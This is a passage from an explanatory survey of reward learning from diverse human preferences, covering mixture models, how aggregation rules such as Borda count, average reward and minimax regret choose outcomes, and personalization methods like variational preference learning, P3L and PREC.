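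A fairer test would fit a single Plackett–Luce reward to the same answers. This would have needed no new data, and Myers and colleagues had already fitted single-reward models in their simulations. The mixture would probably still do better in LunarLander, where the two instructions are nearly opposite, but by less than 2.32. On Fetch, a better baseline could reduce or remove the mixture's advantage.

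Even a clear advantage in log-likelihood would not guarantee better behaviour. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) reviewed measures for evaluating reward learning and found that most fall into two classes, both of which can fail to indicate how good the robot's learned behaviour is. In the 2021 user studies, no robot or simulated craft acted on the rewards learned from participants, so nobody could judge the resulting behaviour.

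Another experiment in Bıyık's thesis shows that a learned reward can predict people's answers much better without producing trajectories they rate much higher. Eighteen people gave feedback on a robot's trajectories, either by choosing between two of them or by indicating how strongly they preferred one. With random queries, the rewards learned from preference strength gave much better predictions, with a log-likelihood of −36.2 for ten test answers, compared with −51.2 for simple choices. But participants rated the best trajectories according to the two learned rewards about equally, at 3.6 and 3.9 out of 5. Bıyık's explanation is that the ratings depend only on whether the robot finds a good trajectory, while the log-likelihood also depends on how well it can compare bad ones.

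## Choosing what to do once several rewards are known

A learned mixture describes what each component prefers, but the robot still has to put its one banana on one shelf. Designers who fit a single reward to everybody's answers face the same decision, and usually make it without noticing. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a single Bradley–Terry reward fitted to pairwise comparisons from a mixed population orders the options by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each option by its average chance of winning a comparison with another option. The proof assumes unlimited answers, equally many for every pair, and a reward that can give each option any score. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that the rule applies even when designers mean to stay neutral about how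 to combine preferences.

This is why a single reward ranked the middle shelf first in the banana example. A gives 60% of the answers and favours the top shelf, and B gives 40% and favours the bottom. The middle shelf wins 54.2% of its comparisons, the top 53.6% and the bottom 42.3%.

Borda count can select a shared second choice, which is sometimes a sensible compromise, but it depends on how often people choose an option, not on how much they gain from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The trained chatbot therefore mentions the grant less often, which helps most users a little and harms the poorer ones a lot.

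The rule also gives people a reason to answer tactically. If a tenth of A's members answered as though the middle shelf were the worst and the bottom shelf second best, the top shelf would win. If more than about 55% of them did this, the bottom shelf would win instead, and the banana would be placed with the toys.

The result can even depend on how often each option is shown. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and three possible answers from a language model. One type gives the answers rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average reward, and a model trained on these users' comparisons favors it when the third answer makes up 2% of the answers shown. At 4%, the model favors the first answer. The paper also estimates rewards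 from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys, and finds that showing the options in different proportions could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136.

### Personal, group and compromise policies

With separate rewards, designers can deliberately choose what the robot does, for example by having it work out which component fits the person it is serving. Before it asks anything, the mixture gives a 60% chance that this person belongs to A. If the robot asks whether the top or the bottom shelf is better and the person says the bottom, the chance of B rises from 40% to 80% by Bayes' rule. A second, equally informative answer would raise it to 96%. The robot needs few questions because it has already learned the weights from other people's answers. While it is still unsure, the middle shelf is a reasonable hedge because it has the highest expected reward as long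 as neither component is more than 61% likely.

This works only if the person sticks to one component, so it could fail for the driver who is usually timid but aggressive when late. It also doesn't help two people who share a kitchen and want the same banana on different shelves. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy for everyone may be better when a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

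Designers could instead train one policy for each component in advance and assign people to policies, mainly because they can test a handful of policies thoroughly. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of powered leg exoskeletons, which need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation before medical use in the United States. Repeating these steps for every user's own policy would be very expensive.

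Separate policies don't always serve each group better. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated annotators from four countries using opinion-poll data, grouped them by their answers, and trained a language model for each group. For each country, they used the model that suited it best. Accuracy was higher than with a single model trained on everybody for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), but lower for Indonesia (71.5% against 73.2%) and Mexico (74.7% against 75.4%). But the group models favoured the preferred answers by a wider margin in all four countries.

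If everyone has to live with the same behaviour, designers usually compromise by choosing the policy with the highest average reward. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends this choice with a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Under the theorem, society must maximise the sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both satisfy the standard axioms for rational choice under risk, society treats people alike, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives a version with a weighted sum, which leaves open whose utility should count for more, and criticises this kind of aggregation on practical, political and foundational grounds.

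Shirali and colleagues give a more technical argument for averages. Comparisons don't reveal whether a constant has been added to all of one group's rewards, but such a constant shifts every option's average equally and so leaves their order unchanged. They proved that, among rules that score an option using only the groups' rewards for that option, weighted sums are essentially the only ones whose rankings never depend on these undetectable changes. They recommend weighting each person equally.

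The average reward is hard to learn from anonymous pairs, but it can be computed from the separate rewards that a mixture learned from rankings provides. Shirali and colleagues also found a way to learn the average without separate rewards, if one member of every type answers each question. Their method uses only the unanimous answers. In the banana example, A's members choose top over middle with odds of 2 to 1, and B's choose middle over top with odds of 3 to 1. When one member of each type answers and they agree, the odds are 3 to 2 that they chose the middle, which the equally weighted average reward also favours. In a test with three simulated types of user who wanted long, short or medium-length text, a reward model trained this way matched the true average on 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training on the pooled answers. The drawback is that the method discards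 every answer on which people disagree. Shirali and colleagues suggest that fitting separate rewards and then averaging them may be more practical.

An average can sacrifice a small group completely. If A supplied 90% of the answers, the banana would go on the top shelf however much B's members disliked it. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) instead maximises the reward of whichever group has the lowest reward. This minimum does depend on the undetectable constants. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid the problem by using regret, which is how far a group falls short of the reward it would get from its own best policy. For a single choice of trajectory, component m's regret is

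$$\text{regret}_m(\xi) = \max_{\xi'} R_m(\xi') - R_m(\xi)$$

Any constant added to Rₘ cancels. They then look for the policy whose largest regret, over all groups, is as small as possible.

In the four-country test, the worst-off group had a regret of 1.73 under this rule, 3.18 under a single model trained on everybody, and 3.54 under an even blend of the group models. In the test with artificial personalities, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. The rule therefore left the worst-off group with less regret than either alternative, as intended, at least for simulated people and for regret calculated from the learned models.

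### The same mixture, different shelves

The banana example shows how much the choice of shelf depends on the rule. A's rewards for the top, middle and bottom shelves are 1.79, 1.10 and 0, and B's are 0, 1.10 and 1.79. With shares of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the average reward is 1.10 for the middle shelf and 1.08 for the top. The table shows which shelf each rule selects, first with these numbers and then after one change at a time.

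| Change | Highest average reward | Highest minimum reward | Lowest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| A supplies 70% of the answers | Top | Middle | Middle |
| A's rewards double | Top | Middle | Middle |
| A's rewards triple | Top | Middle | Top |
| B's rewards all rise by 2 | Middle | Top | Middle |

No ranking could reveal the change in the last row. It gives group A the lower reward on every shelf, so a rule meant to protect the worst-off group chooses A's favourite shelf. Regret does not change in this case, but it still depends on the scale of the rewards.

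The scale is a problem because, in these models, larger gaps between rewards mean more consistent choices. If A's rewards double, its members choose top over middle 80% of the time instead of 67%. They might be more consistent because they care more about the banana, or only because they watched the videos more carefully. Raising A's rewards by 6% is enough to change which shelf has the highest average. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) makes the same objection to adding up rewards, and notes that economists and philosophers have long doubted that one person's utility can be compared with another's. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) finds a similar difficulty with minimax regret even for one person whose preferences change, because it requires comparing regrets under different reward functions.

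One remedy is to put everyone's rewards on a common scale. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* because their method learned rewards of very different sizes for different users. They replaced each reward with the chance that the user would prefer that option to another one, which always lies between 0 and 1. For A this gives the shelves 0.76, 0.54 and 0.20, and for B the same numbers in reverse order. The change helped them train a policy that adapts to each user, but it doesn't settle what a compromise between users should be. Averaging the new scores with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives the Borda counts again.

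The shares are also a poor guide to how much each group should count, because they measure how many answers came from each group, not how many people belong to it. In the Fetch study by Myers and colleagues, an average weighted by shares would give one member of each pair about one and a half times the weight of the other, only because that person answered about 60% of the questions. Designers who know the size of each group can weight by that instead. They might also want to give disadvantaged people extra weight, which Shirali and colleagues accept as a legitimate choice for policymakers.

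Some components also should not influence the choice. Suppose everyone agrees with A, but a few people misread the instructions and rank the shelves from worst to best. A mixture could give those answers their own component. The average would hardly change, and the top shelf would still win. But minimising the largest regret does not weight components by their shares, so the few mistaken rankings would move the banana to the middle shelf.

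Some methods use several "experts" that don't represent different people. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains four reward models and blends their scores with weights that depend on the trajectory, so the predicted reward for a given trajectory is the same for everyone who watches it. This may handle messy data better, but it provides no separate group rewards to use in building a compromise.

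### Learning about a new user

Several later methods focus more on individuals and drop some of the restrictions of the 2021 work. Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning doesn't assume a fixed number of groups. A neural network takes a few comparisons by one user and produces a hidden vector, a short list of numbers that summarises that user's tastes, along with a measure of uncertainty. A reward model then uses the vector to score the options. The developers train both networks together to predict people's answers. The system can then infer a new user's vector from a few comparisons without retraining.

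In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, the resulting policies usually reached the user's goal, while policies based on a single reward did not. Choosing questions by information gain halved the number needed for the same performance. Poddar and colleagues also tested reward models for language models on two simulated users, one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty. The method predicted 75% of the users' choices, compared with 50% for a single reward. The data included only pairs on which the users disagreed, so a single reward could hardly have done better than chance.

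The method requires data on which answers came from the same person. P3L, a method by Kalra and colleagues, does not. They first train a network, without preference labels, to turn each trajectory into a list of numbers. For every anonymous comparison, they subtract the rejected trajectory's numbers from those of the preferred one. They then use principal component analysis to find a small set of directions in which these differences vary most. After a new user answers some questions, directions that predict the answers well get more weight in that user's reward.

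P3L learns from anonymous pairs without having to recover the groups, which other work shows is often impossible with such data. Reversing an answer only changes the sign of the difference between two trajectories, so the answers affect the directions in which these differences vary only through the average difference. The directions therefore mainly describe how the trajectories differ, and nearly all the information about what a new user wants comes from that user's own answers. For the same reason, P3L doesn't estimate how many people want what, which designers would need to know for a compromise based on average reward.

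Kalra and colleagues tested P3L with simulated users who each cared about a single objective, such as driving fast or reaching a particular target. The anonymous version predicted new answers better than variational preference learning in all six settings. On a task with four targets for a robot arm to reach, it predicted 93.5% of answers correctly, compared with 52.0% for variational preference learning and 54.7% for a single reward. Training took about 4 seconds instead of 225.

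In a simulated kitchen where users wanted one of two jobs done, such as opening the microwave, the anonymous version of P3L predicted 90% of answers correctly, but its policies did the right job only 33% of the time. Variational preference learning managed 36%. With four possible jobs, the success rates were 5% and 10%, respectively. A version of P3L that knew who had given each answer reached 83% with two jobs and 66% with four. Anonymity therefore hurt the policies more than the prediction scores alone would suggest.

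PREC, a method Kim and colleagues published in July 2026, keeps explicit groups of users. Each user watches short clips of a robot's movement and labels each one good or bad. PREC first learns general features of the movement from everybody's clips, ignoring the labels. It then alternates between assigning each user to the group whose reward best explains their labels and refitting the rewards. When it refits a group's reward, it also gives a little weight to users in other groups, which keeps a very small group's reward from overfitting. Finally, PREC trains one policy per group.

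The designers choose the number of groups according to how many policies they can test. A wrong number is therefore less worrying than in the 2021 method, because nobody has to assume that the population contains exactly three kinds of people.

Unlike rankings, good-or-bad labels can also determine the additive constant in a person's rewards, because raising all the rewards by the same amount makes the model predict more "good" labels. But the zero point still doesn't mean the same thing for everyone, because some people judge more harshly than others. Kim and colleagues' tests avoid this problem because all their simulated users call a clip good when its score exceeds 0.5.

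Those tests used 30 simulated users and four simulated walking or running robots, with 50 or 100 labels per user. Kim and colleagues scored each user's satisfaction from 0 to 1 and compared methods on the average score, the average for the worst-off 30% of users, and the geometric mean, which penalises inequality. When the labels had no errors, three or five group policies scored higher for every robot, on all three measures, than a single shared policy, a separate policy for each user, or variational preference learning. The pattern largely held when they altered 16% or 28% of the labels. Some users still had low satisfaction. On the four-legged Ant robot, for example, the worst-off 30% averaged 0.165 across the versions with two, three and five policies.

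The table compares what the four methods require and what they learn.

| Method | What people provide | Must answers be linked to a person? | Features | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myers and colleagues | Rankings of six trajectories | No | Designed by hand | Several rewards and their shares |
| Poddar and colleagues | Pairwise comparisons | Yes | Learned | A reward that varies with each user's hidden vector |
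| Kalra and colleagues | Pairwise comparisons | No, but it helps a lot | Learned | Shared directions, weighted for each user |
| Kim and colleagues | Good or bad labels | Yes | Learned | One reward per group of users |

With learned features, a designer doesn't have to list in advance everything that might matter, but the features are harder to inspect. With the 2021 method, a designer can see that a component puts a high weight on the bottom shelf. PREC and variational preference learning also assume that a person's preferences stay the same across answers, whereas the 2021 mixture lets one person switch between modes. Neither Kalra and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues compared their method with the 2021 mixture, and both groups tested only with simulated users.
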